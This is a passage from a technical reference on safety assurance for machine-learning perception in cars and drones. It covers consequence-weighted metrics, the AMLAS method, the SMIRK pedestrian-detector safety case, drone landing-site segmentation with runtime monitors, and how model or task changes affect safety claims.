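Newer metrics weight errors by their consequences. Calim, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation*, studied networks meant to guide blind pedestrians. The paper's main safety measure is how much road a network labels as sidewalk, because that error could lead someone into traffic.

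| Network | mIoU | Road-as-sidewalk error rate |
|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, trained for accuracy | 0.715 | 0.097 |
| UPerNet, balanced | 0.714 | 0.084 |
| SegFormer | 0.699 | 0.099 |
| DeepLabV3Plus | 0.690 | 0.079 |

The network with the best mIoU was not the safest. The two UPerNet versions differ mainly in the order in which Calim and colleagues added two kinds of extra training data, and the balanced version made 13% fewer dangerous errors with almost the same mIoU. But the safety measure can be misleading when used alone. Networks trained first on Cityscapes and then on the pedestrian-view images labelled less road as sidewalk than networks trained only on the pedestrian-view images (0.088 against 0.102), yet their mIoU was 0.55 instead of 0.68 and they were much worse at recognising sidewalk. Calim and colleagues did not count the lower error rate as a safety gain. They also did no tests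 with users, so the error rate is only an indirect measure of danger.

For drones, *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) uses a metric that is closer to the hazard. It counts a landing as successful only if a circle of 0.5 metres around the landing point contains no high-risk pixels. Errors outside that circle do not affect the result, however many there are.

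*SkyShield* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses occupancy prediction for drones flying below 20 metres. In its simulated data, 82.78% of the cells are free space and only 0.016% contain pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. Its metric gives more weight to errors in cells the drone could soon reach. At 5 m/s, an error 5 metres away has a weight of 2.2, one 20 metres away has a weight of 1.3, and one beyond 25 metres has a weight of 1. The best network scores 28.9% on ordinary mIoU and 19.1% on the new metric, but most of that gap arises because the new metric leaves free space out of the average. Without free space, ordinary mIoU would be 20.2%, so the extra weight on nearby errors lowers the score by only about one point.

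### Safety metrics for detection

Gamerdinger and colleagues' safety score weights each missed object by how soon a collision could follow and how badly it could injure someone. In one simulated scene, a car approaches a junction and does not detect a vehicle coming from the left. The F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most other objects, while the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicles converge. The researchers created such misses with artificial sensor models, so the scene shows what the metric responds to but not how real detectors perform.

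*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that its score relates to collisions. The score is higher when a predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is not too far away. Across detectors, combining this score with the standard nuScenes benchmark score gave a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate in simulation, compared with 0.699 for mAP. This supports using the combined score to compare models, but a correlation does not give the collision rate of any one model. The coverage part also does not penalize boxes that are too large or too near, so it is suited to assessing the risk of failing to brake but is a poor measure of needless braking.

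Liao and colleagues also trained a complete driving network to focus more on the near side of each object. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team selecting models by that score would have rejected the one with the lower collision rate.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express a missed object as the braking it would require. For a stationary object, the formula reduces to

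a = v² / (2(R − vt))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. At 40 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a person missed at 50 metres requires 1.3 m/s², which is gentle. At 20 metres the figure is 3.7, and at 10 metres it is 9.3, close to the limit of the brakes.

Kaul and colleagues score a ghost object by multiplying the average braking it would cause by how long it lasts. This score can reverse a ranking based on counts. On nuScenes, one system produced 40,172 ghost cars and another produced 36,239, but the second system's ghosts lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total.

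Kaul and colleagues set thresholds for critical errors, and between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below them. Their filter does not account for lanes, so not all the errors it rates critical are dangerous. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the test car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the metrics for finding errors worth examining, but not for certification.

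### One score in place of three requirements

Hawkins's road-sign example, published by the British Standards Institution, has three requirements, covering missed signs, false signs and position, and tests them all with a single threshold, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This test is sufficient only if every detector that reaches 0.90 also meets all three requirements.

The safety argument has to rule out boxes that pass the mAP's overlap test but break the 1.2-metre limit on position. Hawkins has this the wrong way round, asking developers to show that boxes that fail the test also break the limit. Suppose the system estimates distance from the height of the box. A box centred on a sign 50 metres away, but 10% too small in both directions, has an IoU of 0.81 and passes at either common threshold. Yet it places the sign 5.6 metres too far away. Keeping this error below 1.2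 metres would take an IoU of about 0.95. The overlap test does catch sideways errors of 1.2 metres, because a box that far to one side of a sign 75 centimetres wide doesn't overlap it.

A passing AP score also does not ensure that the detector meets the requirement on missed signs. A detector that finds only 92% of stop signs can pass, and AP does not show how many it finds at the confidence threshold the car will use. Averaging AP over all 43 sign classes in the data would be worse, because if the other 42 classes scored 0.92, the AP for stop signs could be as low as 0.06 and the mean would still be 0.90.

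If every test image contains a stop sign, the score doesn't measure how often the detector falsely reports one in frames that have none. The sound approach is to test each requirement separately at the chosen confidence threshold and use mAP only to compare candidate models during training.

### Test data

The labels have to match the task. Hawkins's rule that a box must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part, has no equivalent in semantic segmentation, where labellers mark only what is visible. A team cannot derive masks from boxes. It can draw boxes around existing instance masks, but those boxes will break the rule because they cover only the visible parts.

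The labelling rule also affects what the test leaves out. Calim and colleagues gave an "ignore" label to classes that they could not translate reliably between datasets, and excluded those pixels from training and scoring. This is sensible for comparing models, but if a chain across a driveway has the "ignore" label, a network can classify it as "road" without lowering its score. Safety testers should label such objects as obstacles, or at least report how much of the image they ignore.

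A change in scoring rules can look like a change in the detector. Liao and colleagues scored one detector at 34.9% when they counted every object visible from a roadside camera. The same detector scored 61.9% when they counted only objects visible from the car, changed the overlap thresholds and left out empty cases. The second rule excludes people completely hidden from the car's camera. No camera detector on the car could find them, but the car may still hit them, so the safety case has to address them elsewhere, for example by limiting speed beside parked vans.

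Test images also have to cover the conditions in the ODD. Hawkins lists levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage that make 1,728 combinations, and requires samples of every viable one. If all were viable, the example's roughly 52,000 images would provide about 30 per combination, which is fewer than one for each type of sign. Hawkins therefore adds artificial images and extra difficult cases. With many difficult cases added, the test set's overall error rate no longer matches the rate on the road. If a detector misses 2% of signs in clear air and 20% in fog, it misses 11% on a test set that is half fog, but 2.9% on roads with fog 5% of the time. Reporting the error rate for each condition separately avoids confusing the two.

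Pixels are not independent samples, because whatever makes a network miss one pixel of a person usually makes it miss the rest. Suppose a network misses 3 of 100 distant pedestrians completely and labels the others correctly. Counting people gives a miss rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. Counting their 12,000 pixels as independent samples gives the same rate but an interval from 2.7% to 3.3%, which overstates the precision of the estimate.

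Successive frames have the same problem, which is why Patel and Jung count recordings when they calculate sample sizes. Maier-Hein and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in medicine, where researchers ignore that several images come from one patient. Near-identical frames can also end up in both the training and test data. Gao and colleagues split 116 of their 120 simulated flights by time, using the first 10 seconds for training and the last second for testing. No test frame is then adjacent to a training frame, but about 2,900 of the 3,800 test frames still come from flights the network trained on. Only three test flights are new, so they are the best evidence of how the network would perform elsewhere. A team testing a car should keep whole drives, and preferably whole streets, out of the training data.

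## Building the safety case: a pedestrian detector and a landing-site segmenter

A passing test result supports a safety case only if the team can show which requirement it tested, where that requirement came from and why the test images were suitable. AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components, sets out the steps for producing this evidence. Hawkins and colleagues published it as guidance in 2021, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revised it and rebuilt its last stage.

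A research consortium in Sweden used the 2021 AMLAS guidance to write and publish a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector called SMIRK. Researchers in Toulouse analysed and tested a drone that uses semantic segmentation to choose an emergency landing site. The drone work is not a full AMLAS case, but it covers enough to show how the argument changes with the perception task.

### The six stages of AMLAS

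AMLAS starts from the safety requirements produced by the hazard analysis of the whole system. The team then works through six stages and returns to an earlier one whenever a test exposes a problem.

| Stage | What the team does | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which system safety requirements the component must meet, given its role and surroundings | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
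| 2. Requirements | Turns these into requirements on the model's performance and robustness, and checks them by expert review or simulation | Machine-learning safety requirements, validation results |
| 3. Data | Specifies relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, then collects it | Data requirements and their justification, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, validation results |
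| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, records the reasons for design decisions and selects a model | The model, a development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that played no part in its development | Verification results, a justification of the verification data |
| 6. Deployment | Checks the model on its final hardware and in the complete system | A log of assumptions, a platform check, an integration test plan and its results |

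Each stage ends with one part of the safety argument. AMLAS provides a Goal Structuring Notation template for each part, with blanks for the component's name, its requirements and the evidence. The completed parts form one safety case for the component.

Developers train and tune models on the first of the three datasets and compare candidates on the second. People independent of the developers have to provide the third, the verification data. It doesn't have to be balanced, and Paterson and colleagues recommend filling it with realistic but difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

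The 2021 guidance has 17 activities and 34 lettered documents, and the 2025 version has 18 and 36. Most of the difference is in stage 6. The 2021 version required a log of the errors the team expected from the model, so that engineers could design the rest of the system to handle them. The 2025 version replaces this with a log of deployment assumptions about hardware, sensors, software libraries and the inputs the model is likely to receive. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the team must rerun the verification tests on that computer.

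The letters that label the documents have also changed. Document DD is the error log in the 2021 version and the assumptions log in the 2025 version, so a team updating an older case has to check every cross-reference. The team should also keep the error log, because whoever designs the planner needs to know how the detector tends to fail.

### SMIRK and its two hazards

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues present a driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians. It runs only in a simulator, and they warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. Its detector is a small version of YOLOv5, which newer detectors outperform. The results are useful as a worked safety argument but are weak evidence of what detectors can do now.

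In SMIRK, a radar tracks objects ahead, and when one would hit the car within four seconds, the detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it draws a box, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the contents resemble the training images. It compresses and rebuilds the picture, and a large difference between the original and the rebuilt version suggests an unfamiliar object. Rules then remove impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If a detection remains, the car brakes at full power.

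A workshop on hazards and risks identified two ways the component could cause harm. First, SMIRK could miss a pedestrian and fail to brake. This could easily be fatal, but the driver can still use the brake pedal. Second, SMIRK could brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which is called ghost braking. This can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent ghost braking.

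SMIRK's ODD is limited to single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues kept the ODD this narrow so that they could finish a complete safety case. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 AMLAS documents. The half-hidden pedestrian beside a parked van is outside this ODD because it includes no vans.

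### Six requirements and 5,028 scenarios

SMIRK has six performance requirements, adapted from an earlier pedestrian study:

1. Within 80 metres, the component identifies pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%.
2. Within 50 metres, it misses no more than 7% of them.
3. Within 80 metres, it produces no more than 0.1 false positives per 100 images.
4. In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
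5. It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
6. It processes at least ten images a second.

Under four robustness requirements, the component must also work throughout the ODD and for people of any size, appearance or upright pose. These requirements do not cover someone sitting or lying on the road.

All the images come from the simulator. The team scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, or 4,928 in total. In 560 of the 616, the person crosses the road from either side, with every combination of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, the person moves along the road. Another 100 scenarios show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road, as examples of objects that should not trigger braking.

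The team divided the data by pedestrian figure, so no figure appears in both the training and the test data. It trained the detector on two men and a woman, used another man and woman for internal tests, and kept a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker for verification. However, the 208,884 verification images show only these three figures, so they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on others.

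### Did SMIRK meet its requirements?

Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification tests. The table gives the results for the first four requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2. Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| 3. False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | **0.21%** | 0.015% |
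| 4. Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | **2.3%** |

SMIRK met the last two requirements easily. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image in the braking tests took 52 milliseconds to process.

The detector alone fails the third requirement, largely because it mistook pyramids for people. Adding the anomaly detector fixes this, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. But their results for the fourth requirement use a limit of 3%, and the requirement allows only 1%. Under the 1% limit, the detector passes alone but fails with the anomaly detector added. On the verification data, then, neither version of the component meets all the requirements as written.

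Borg and colleagues calculate accuracy by dividing the number of correctly detected pedestrians by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian. A perfect detector would therefore score only 96.3% on this data. If a tenth of the images contained no pedestrian, it would score 90% and fail.

### The construction worker

The anomaly detector also raises the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses are within 50 metres, and 92% of them are images of the construction worker. The pedestrian detector alone missed him in 54 images. The complete component missed him in 2,600, or 3.8% of the images that show him, compared with 0.13% for the businesswoman.

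This is probably because his clothes look unlike anything in the training data. An anomaly detector that rejects unfamiliar objects will also reject unfamiliar people, so the protection against ghost braking increases the risk of failing to brake for a pedestrian. The percentages may understate this effect, because SMIRK keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once. A single rejection can therefore prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

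Borg and colleagues instead discuss children, whom the detector often missed or boxed badly beyond 80 metres, a distance outside the requirements. Closer to the car, people at the edge of the image are a greater concern, because a person who steps out may well appear there first. The detector alone missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres and 165 who were partly outside the image, so these are probably the same cases. It found 84% of the people cut off by the edge, and adding the anomaly detector reduced this to 78%.

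### Braking in the complete system

The team then tested the whole system. Six properties of a pedestrian scenario, such as the person's speed and the car's speed, give 2,430 combinations. The team ran 25 of them, chosen so that every pair of settings occurs at least once. This guarantees a test with a child and a fast car, and a test with a child close to the car, but not a test with a child close to a fast car. Another 13 tests used the simple shapes, and the team repeated the tests with small random changes.

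SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the person started 15 metres away and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. In the other, the person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 m/s.

The second result needs an explanation, which Borg and colleagues do not give. The car and the runner were approaching each other at about 19 m/s, so they had about a second before impact. A second of hard braking should slow the car by several metres per second. According to the log, SMIRK sent the brake command at the first opportunity, so an assessor should ask what happened after that. Both tests still count as passes, because the safety requirement is only to start braking when a collision is imminent, not to avoid the collision.

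### What the SMIRK team learned

Simulated images made it easy to vary the pedestrian, but they contained little else, because someone has to add every object in a simulated scene. Real footage is full of bins, signs and animals, from which a detector can learn to recognize what isn't a pedestrian. The team had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the detector could distinguish people from simple shapes. How to specify such negative examples for simulated data remains an open question.

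The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what the test scores meant. A box that overlaps a pedestrian by less than half counts as a false positive, even though braking for it would be correct. In one image, a single pixel below the person's arm probably made the ground-truth box much larger and caused a reasonable detection to be scored as an error. Borg and colleagues therefore use "false positive" only for the model's output and "ghost braking" for what the car does.

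Choosing the best model also involved a safety decision. By default, YOLOv5 ranks candidate models mainly by how tightly their boxes fit. The team switched to a score with a single overlap threshold of 0.5 because assessors would find it easier to interpret.

The team needed several attempts to get the anomaly detector working. When given the whole image, it detected nightfall or heavy fog but missed a cone on the road, because the background obscured the difference. It worked better on the contents of the pedestrian detector's bounding box, stretched to a standard shape. It was so unreliable for objects within 10 metres of the car that the team switched it off at that range.

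Companies in the project were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest legal liability. The team removed most of the record of who contributed what, and accepts that this weakens the work. An assessor of a commercial safety case would need that record to judge whether the testers were independent.

### Where a falling drone may land

The drone case starts from a different accident, a drone crashing in a city. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) considers a 7-kilogram drone that carries emergency equipment, such as a defibrillator, 120 metres above a city. If it fell freely, it would hit the ground at 48.5 m/s. The paper's emergency landing function is for a drone that has lost its navigation but can still control its path.

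The severity scale runs from 1 (no effect) to 5 (several deaths). Causing a road accident is a 5 and hitting a person is a 4. A parachute reduces the rating for hitting a person to 2 because the drone lands more gently. The rating for a road accident stays at 5 because even a slow drone can make drivers crash. The safest plan is therefore to find a place away from busy roads, fly there and open the parachute.

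This reverses some priorities of pedestrian braking. The parachute still limits the harm if the network labels a person as grass, but several people may die if it labels a road as grass.

European drone operators assess risk using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It gives credit for planning a flight over thinly populated ground, but not for finding a safe landing site from live images. Guerin and colleagues propose criteria for giving that credit. At the lowest level, the chosen site must contain no high-risk area, and the method must work in the conditions of the operation. Higher levels also require an allowance for wind, delays and single failures. For medium confidence in the function, the operator must test it on public data and on video from the place of operation, and must monitor the network in flight. High confidence also requires validation by an independent body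 and tests in a wide range of light and weather.

### From pixel labels to a landing site

Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, turn these priorities into an algorithm. They train a segmentation network on UAVid, a set of aerial images labelled with eight classes. Four of these are forbidden: roads, buildings, moving cars and parked cars. The algorithm avoids all roads and buildings because the labels do not separate busy roads from quiet ones, or roofs from walls.

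Each of the other classes is allowed and has a hazard score. Low vegetation scores 0 and people score 1. "Background", meaning anything outside the other seven classes, scores 2. Trees score 3 because nobody can see what is beneath them.

A possible site must have no forbidden pixel within a safety radius, which is 2 metres plus a margin for errors in height and camera angle. The algorithm groups neighbouring sites, keeps a few from each group and ranks them by

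H = αH_s + (1 − α)H_d

H_s is the average class score within the site, divided by 3 so that it lies between 0 and 1. H_d is 1 when the nearest forbidden pixel is 2 metres away and falls to 0 at 6 metres. Guerin and colleagues weight the two parts equally, so α is 0.5.

Suppose site A is 5 metres from a road and consists of 60% grass, 30% trees and 10% background. Its H_s is (0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2)/3, or 0.37, and its H_d is 0.25, so H is 0.31 with equal weighting. Site B is all grass and 4 metres from the road. Its H_s is 0 and its H_d is 0.5, so H is 0.25 and the drone selects B. If α were 0.3, H would be 0.29 for A and 0.35 for B, and the drone would select A. Choosing α is therefore a safety decision that needs a justification, even when the weights are equal.

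The "background" class is also questionable. Guerin and colleagues allow landing on it, reasoning that they have already excluded the dangerous classes. But UAVid has no class for railway lines, so a railway line would probably count as background and be an acceptable place to land. This gap is in the specification, so it would remain even if the network labelled every pixel correctly.

### What the landing tests showed

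When the researchers ran the site-selection steps on the correct labels from UAVid's training set, they found no errors. This suggests that the remaining danger comes mainly from wrong labels produced by the network, at least in scenes like those in the dataset. They therefore added monitors to check its output before the drone commits to a site.

The simplest monitor examines each proposed site again at full resolution. The network first processes a reduced image, because a full one takes about a minute. Another monitor runs the network several times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. If the monitor rejects the best site, the drone tries the next. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens the parachute where it is.

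The 2021 results consist of two example images. On one, taken at sunset from a different height, the network clearly failed. The monitor caught large areas of road that the network had missed, but Guerin and colleagues acknowledge that it also missed many regions containing roads. The 2022 work has a proper test procedure and concludes that the complete method appears much safer than opening a parachute on the spot.

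In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) tested the full-resolution monitor on 420 images, consisting of 70 originals and versions of them with fog, blur and other disturbances. When they counted each proposed site separately, the monitor caught about 80% of the unsafe ones. But when they compared the sites the drone would finally choose with and without the monitor, it removed only about a third of the hazard (0.108 out of 0.320 on their scale).

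The difference arises because a monitor can also reject a good site. If no other safe site is available, the drone ends up somewhere worse than it would have without the monitor, and a count of caught errors doesn't include these cases.

These results are several years old. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) also assigns risk values to pixels, but it adjusts its safety thresholds to the drone's height and stabilises the chosen landing point over time. These changes let it deal with moving people and vehicles, which a method that chooses from a single image cannot do.

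### How the two arguments differ

| | Pedestrian detector | Landing-site segmenter |
|---|---|---|
| Central claim | It finds the person in the car's path and rejects other objects | The chosen site contains no forbidden ground |
| Most dangerous error | No box for a person | A road labelled as safe ground inside the chosen site |
| Error with little effect | A box slightly too large | A person labelled as grass |
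| Decisions about classes | What counts as a pedestrian | Whether each class is forbidden, and how to score the rest |
| If the monitor rejects the output | The car does not brake, and the driver remains in control | The drone tries another site or opens its parachute |

The detector's safety argument is about objects and has to cover every pedestrian in the ODD, wherever they appear. It also has to balance two opposing hazards, so SMIRK sets separate limits for misses and false positives.

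The safety argument for the segmenter concerns an area that the drone selects. The segmenter can mislabel most of the image without causing harm, provided that it labels the chosen site correctly and its errors don't hide every better site. Because the drone chooses where to land, it can ignore any area where the network is uncertain, which makes the claim easier to support in one respect.

But the algorithm selects the site that appears safest, and a road mislabelled as grass looks ideal. Dangerous errors may therefore be more common in the selected sites than in the image as a whole. An average pixel error rate cannot rule this out, so the evidence has to come from the sites that the complete system selects.

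### Arguing from known weaknesses

AMLAS follows the development process from requirements to deployment. Another approach starts from the known weaknesses of machine learning and argues that each one is absent or under control. Borg and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Willers and colleagues that lists such weaknesses for driving perception, with technical causes and possible remedies. *Landscape of AI Safety Concerns* (2024) develops this approach into a method for building safety cases and illustrates it with a driverless regional train.

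Applied to SMIRK's published results, such a list might begin like this:

| Known weakness | Evidence from SMIRK | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variety in the data | The component often rejected the construction worker | Anyone dressed unlike the three people in the training data |
| Poor results on partly visible objects | It found 78% of people cut off by the image edge | People hidden behind something |
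| Mistakes on unfamiliar objects | It rejected every simple shape in the tests | Animals, bins and other real objects |
| Differences between simulation and reality | None | Whether any of the results hold on a real road |

The last row shows why listing weaknesses is useful. Every AMLAS document for SMIRK can be complete and correct even though the team has never tested the detector on a real photograph, because the safety case covers only the simulator. A list of weaknesses shows that this evidence is missing.

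According to Borg and colleagues, Willers and colleagues left open how to decide when the evidence about a concern is sufficient. A list of concerns also isn't inherently tied to a particular hazard, so a team could deal with every entry without learning whether the car brakes in time. The list works best as a check on a safety case that starts from hazards, in the same way that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using defeaters.

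### Criticisms and replies

Much of this kind of safety case depends on judgement. Under AMLAS, a team argues that its data is "sufficient" and its type of model "appropriate", but AMLAS has no formula for either. The SMIRK team chose its overlap threshold of 0.5 after a discussion, and three of the authors decided in a meeting that two of the final system tests had passed. Paterson and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how to define precise metrics for safety requirements or how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

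The usual reply is that engineers have to make these judgements anyway, and a written argument lets others challenge them. SMIRK supports this reply. Its requirements, data and results are public, so anyone can compare the 1% limit in the fourth requirement with the 3% limit in the results. But someone still has to make the comparison, and in a confidential safety case that has to be an independent assessor.

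A more serious problem is that SMIRK's safety case does not connect the detector's performance to the risk of an accident. AMLAS assumes that the requirements it receives from the system analysis are correct. Hawkins and colleagues state that these requirements should include explicit criteria for acceptable risk, but SMIRK's case sets no limit on collisions or ghost braking per kilometre. Without such limits, nobody can tell from the case whether missing 7% of pedestrians in individual images is safe enough. Their absence is also why the two collisions counted as passes.

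Guerin and colleagues show that results for a single component can be misleading. In a simulated test of pedestrian braking, their monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors but prevented only half the accidents. It also cut the time the car spent moving by 80%, because it kept stopping the car. The simulated car could stop instantly, so the exact figures would not carry over to a real road.

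Paterson and colleagues reply that AMLAS is meant for use with methods that cover the whole system, such as ISO 21448, and that its rule that teams must trace requirements back to hazards is a strength. This is a fair account of its scope, but AMLAS still does not provide the missing calculation. A team can add it in stage 2 with a linking argument like the one Salay and colleagues built for the stopped car.

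There is also little evidence so far that writing such a case makes a system safer. Teams have applied AMLAS to driving, sepsis treatment, wildfire alerts and prostate cancer diagnosis, which shows that they can use it, but Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works. The prostate system gives some encouragement. During deployment, its users found a hazard that the original analysis had missed, in which the system correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the tissue. An accuracy score for the diagnosis alone would have counted those cases as correct. The finding led to a review of the stage 1 hazard analysis.

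## Deciding what kind of change was made and which claims it touches

When a team changes a perception system that already has a safety case, it has to work out which claims still hold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that changes such as retrained models, recalibrated sensors, new tasks and new users can invalidate these claims without causing an obvious failure. It suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a new evaluation of the whole system when core behaviour or exposure to hazards changes. For perception, a team can be more precise by asking what changed in the component's input, its output and the software that uses the output.

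### Five kinds of change

Suppose a detector sends boxes to a tracker, and a planner brakes for the pedestrians being tracked. The team might make any of these changes:

1. A new component for the same task. The team retrains the detector or buys a better one, which still turns images into boxes.
2. The same task in a new environment or with a new sensor. The car moves to a city with trams, or the team fits a wider lens. The network itself may stay the same.
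3. A new task for the same vehicle function. A semantic segmentation network replaces the detector, and the car still has to brake for pedestrians.
4. A new vehicle function. The team keeps the detector but also uses its boxes to decide when the car may turn left across traffic.
5. An end-to-end model. One network turns images into steering and braking, with no list of objects in between.

The table shows how each change affects the safety case. It is original to this reference and derived from ISCaP, the linking argument by Salay and colleagues. "Check" means that the claim may still hold, but the team has to show that it does.

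| Claim | New component | New environment or sensor | New task | New vehicle function | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident situations | Stands | Check | Stands | Redo | Stands, but instructions may add more |
| Exposure to them | Stands if the car drives as before | Redo | Stands if the car drives as before | Redo | Check |
| Dangerous error patterns | Stands | Check | Redo | Redo | Lost |
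| Completeness of the patterns | Check | Check | Redo | Redo | Lost |
| Linking formula | Check | Check | Redo | Redo | Lost |
| Metrics | Stands | Check | Redo | Redo | Lost |
| Measured error rates | Redo | Redo | Redo | Redo | Lost |

One update can combine several changes, such as a new network for a new camera. The team should then check every relevant column and treat a claim as damaged if any of the changes damages it.

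The fourth change is easy to overlook because the model itself has not changed. Salay and colleagues note that two scenarios may both depend on missed objects within 20 metres and still need separate error-rate claims. The detector operates under different conditions in each scenario, so a miss rate measured on cars stopped ahead is not evidence of the miss rate for cars approaching a junction.

### Why a new detector should affect so little

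Salay and colleagues designed ISCaP for teams that retrain often, either because new training images keep arriving or because their training method needs several rounds. Rewriting the safety case each time would take too much work. They argue that the task determines which claims the safety case makes, so a new component directly affects only the lowest-level claims, which limit how often a given error occurs in individual frames. The team can run the new component on the same test sets, then use the formulas to check whether the new error rates still meet the limit on crashes.

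In the stopped-car example, a team could replace the PointPillars detector with another lidar detector that outputs boxes. The scenario, the exposure of 0.0022, the dangerous pattern of 14 misses and the test frames would stay the same. The team would only need to measure the two miss rates again, one for ordinary scenes and one for crowded scenes.

### What falls when the output changes

Salay and colleagues do not work through a change of task. The following derivation from their definitions is this reference's own.

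The accident situation still applies because it is defined only by the vehicles, their speeds and the distance between them. These are the same whether the software draws a box around a stopped car or labels its pixels. The assumed exposure of one stopped car every 500 metres also still applies, as does the share of the accident limit assigned to this situation in the vehicle-level argument. The new network must meet that share too.

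The error pattern no longer applies once the model outputs pixel labels instead of boxes. In ISCaP, a pattern for one frame is a function that takes the correct output and returns the set of wrong outputs that count as dangerous. In the stopped-car case, an output is dangerous if the true box directly ahead has no matching predicted box. Pixel labels contain no boxes, so the team needs a new definition, perhaps based on how much of the car ahead is labelled as an obstacle.

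The completeness claim depends on the pattern, so it fails too. Salay and colleagues argue that, within the scope of their example, only missing boxes could make the car stop braking. A segmentation network could have the same effect by labelling the bottom of the stopped car "road", so that later software places the stopped car too far away. The team has to search for such errors from the beginning.

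The linking formula must also be replaced, because its threshold depends on how the tracker handles missing boxes. The metric must be replaced because it counts frames that show the old error pattern. The crash rate of 1 is the one number that still holds, because no new error pattern can produce a higher rate.

Claims about conditions such as crowding still partly apply after the perception task changes. At most 4.3% of scenes are crowded whichever network the car uses, but crowding may not be what gives a segmentation network trouble.

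*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) supports the general conclusion, though only in a footnote. The footnote gives a move from object detection to semantic segmentation as an example of a change that requires a reworked safety argument, because the two outputs can be wrong in different ways.

### When a plain swap breaks the argument

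Even a new component for the same task can undermine more than the lowest claims, partly because the correlation between errors depends on the component. Suppose a new detector halves the miss rate in ordinary scenes from 0.052 to 0.026, but misses one stopped car in 500 in every frame. It would score better on the frame-level metric, and the old formula would give a lower crash limit, although those undetected cars alone would lead to a crash every 250 kilometres.

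The separate formula that Salay and colleagues propose for unusual cars is only a partial answer, because which cars are unusual depends on the detector. Each new detector therefore needs its own test for consecutive misses.

The completeness claim also depends on the component, because it covers the dangerous errors that component could produce. In the case study, Salay and colleagues assume that if the detector finds the stopped car, it will report the car's position and speed correctly. A new detector might find more cars but place some of them in the next lane. Its miss rate would improve, but the danger from misplaced cars, which the 14-miss pattern doesn't cover, would grow.

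A faster detector raises a different problem because the tracker drops a car after nine misses, regardless of how long they last. Nine misses last 0.9 seconds at PointPillars' ten frames a second, but only 0.45 seconds at 20. At the higher rate, the dangerous interruption of 0.48 seconds takes ten frames, so the threshold becomes 10 + 9 = 19 misses in an approach of 110 frames. With the same miss rate of 0.067 and independent errors, the chance of reaching the threshold rises roughly 11-fold, from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This is a new calculation with Salay and colleagues' formula. They treat the frame rate as part of the task, so by their definition this is more than a change of component, but many teams would call it a simple upgrade. The team could avoid the problem by making the tracker wait for 18 misses before dropping a car.

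Exposure can change as well. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that avoids busy roads because its detector performs badly there. If a new detector handles crowds well, the team may lift the restriction, and the car will then meet more of the situations that arise on busy roads. If the team keeps the restriction but the new detector is weak in low sun, the restriction no longer targets the conditions in which the detector performs badly.

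### Following damage through the argument

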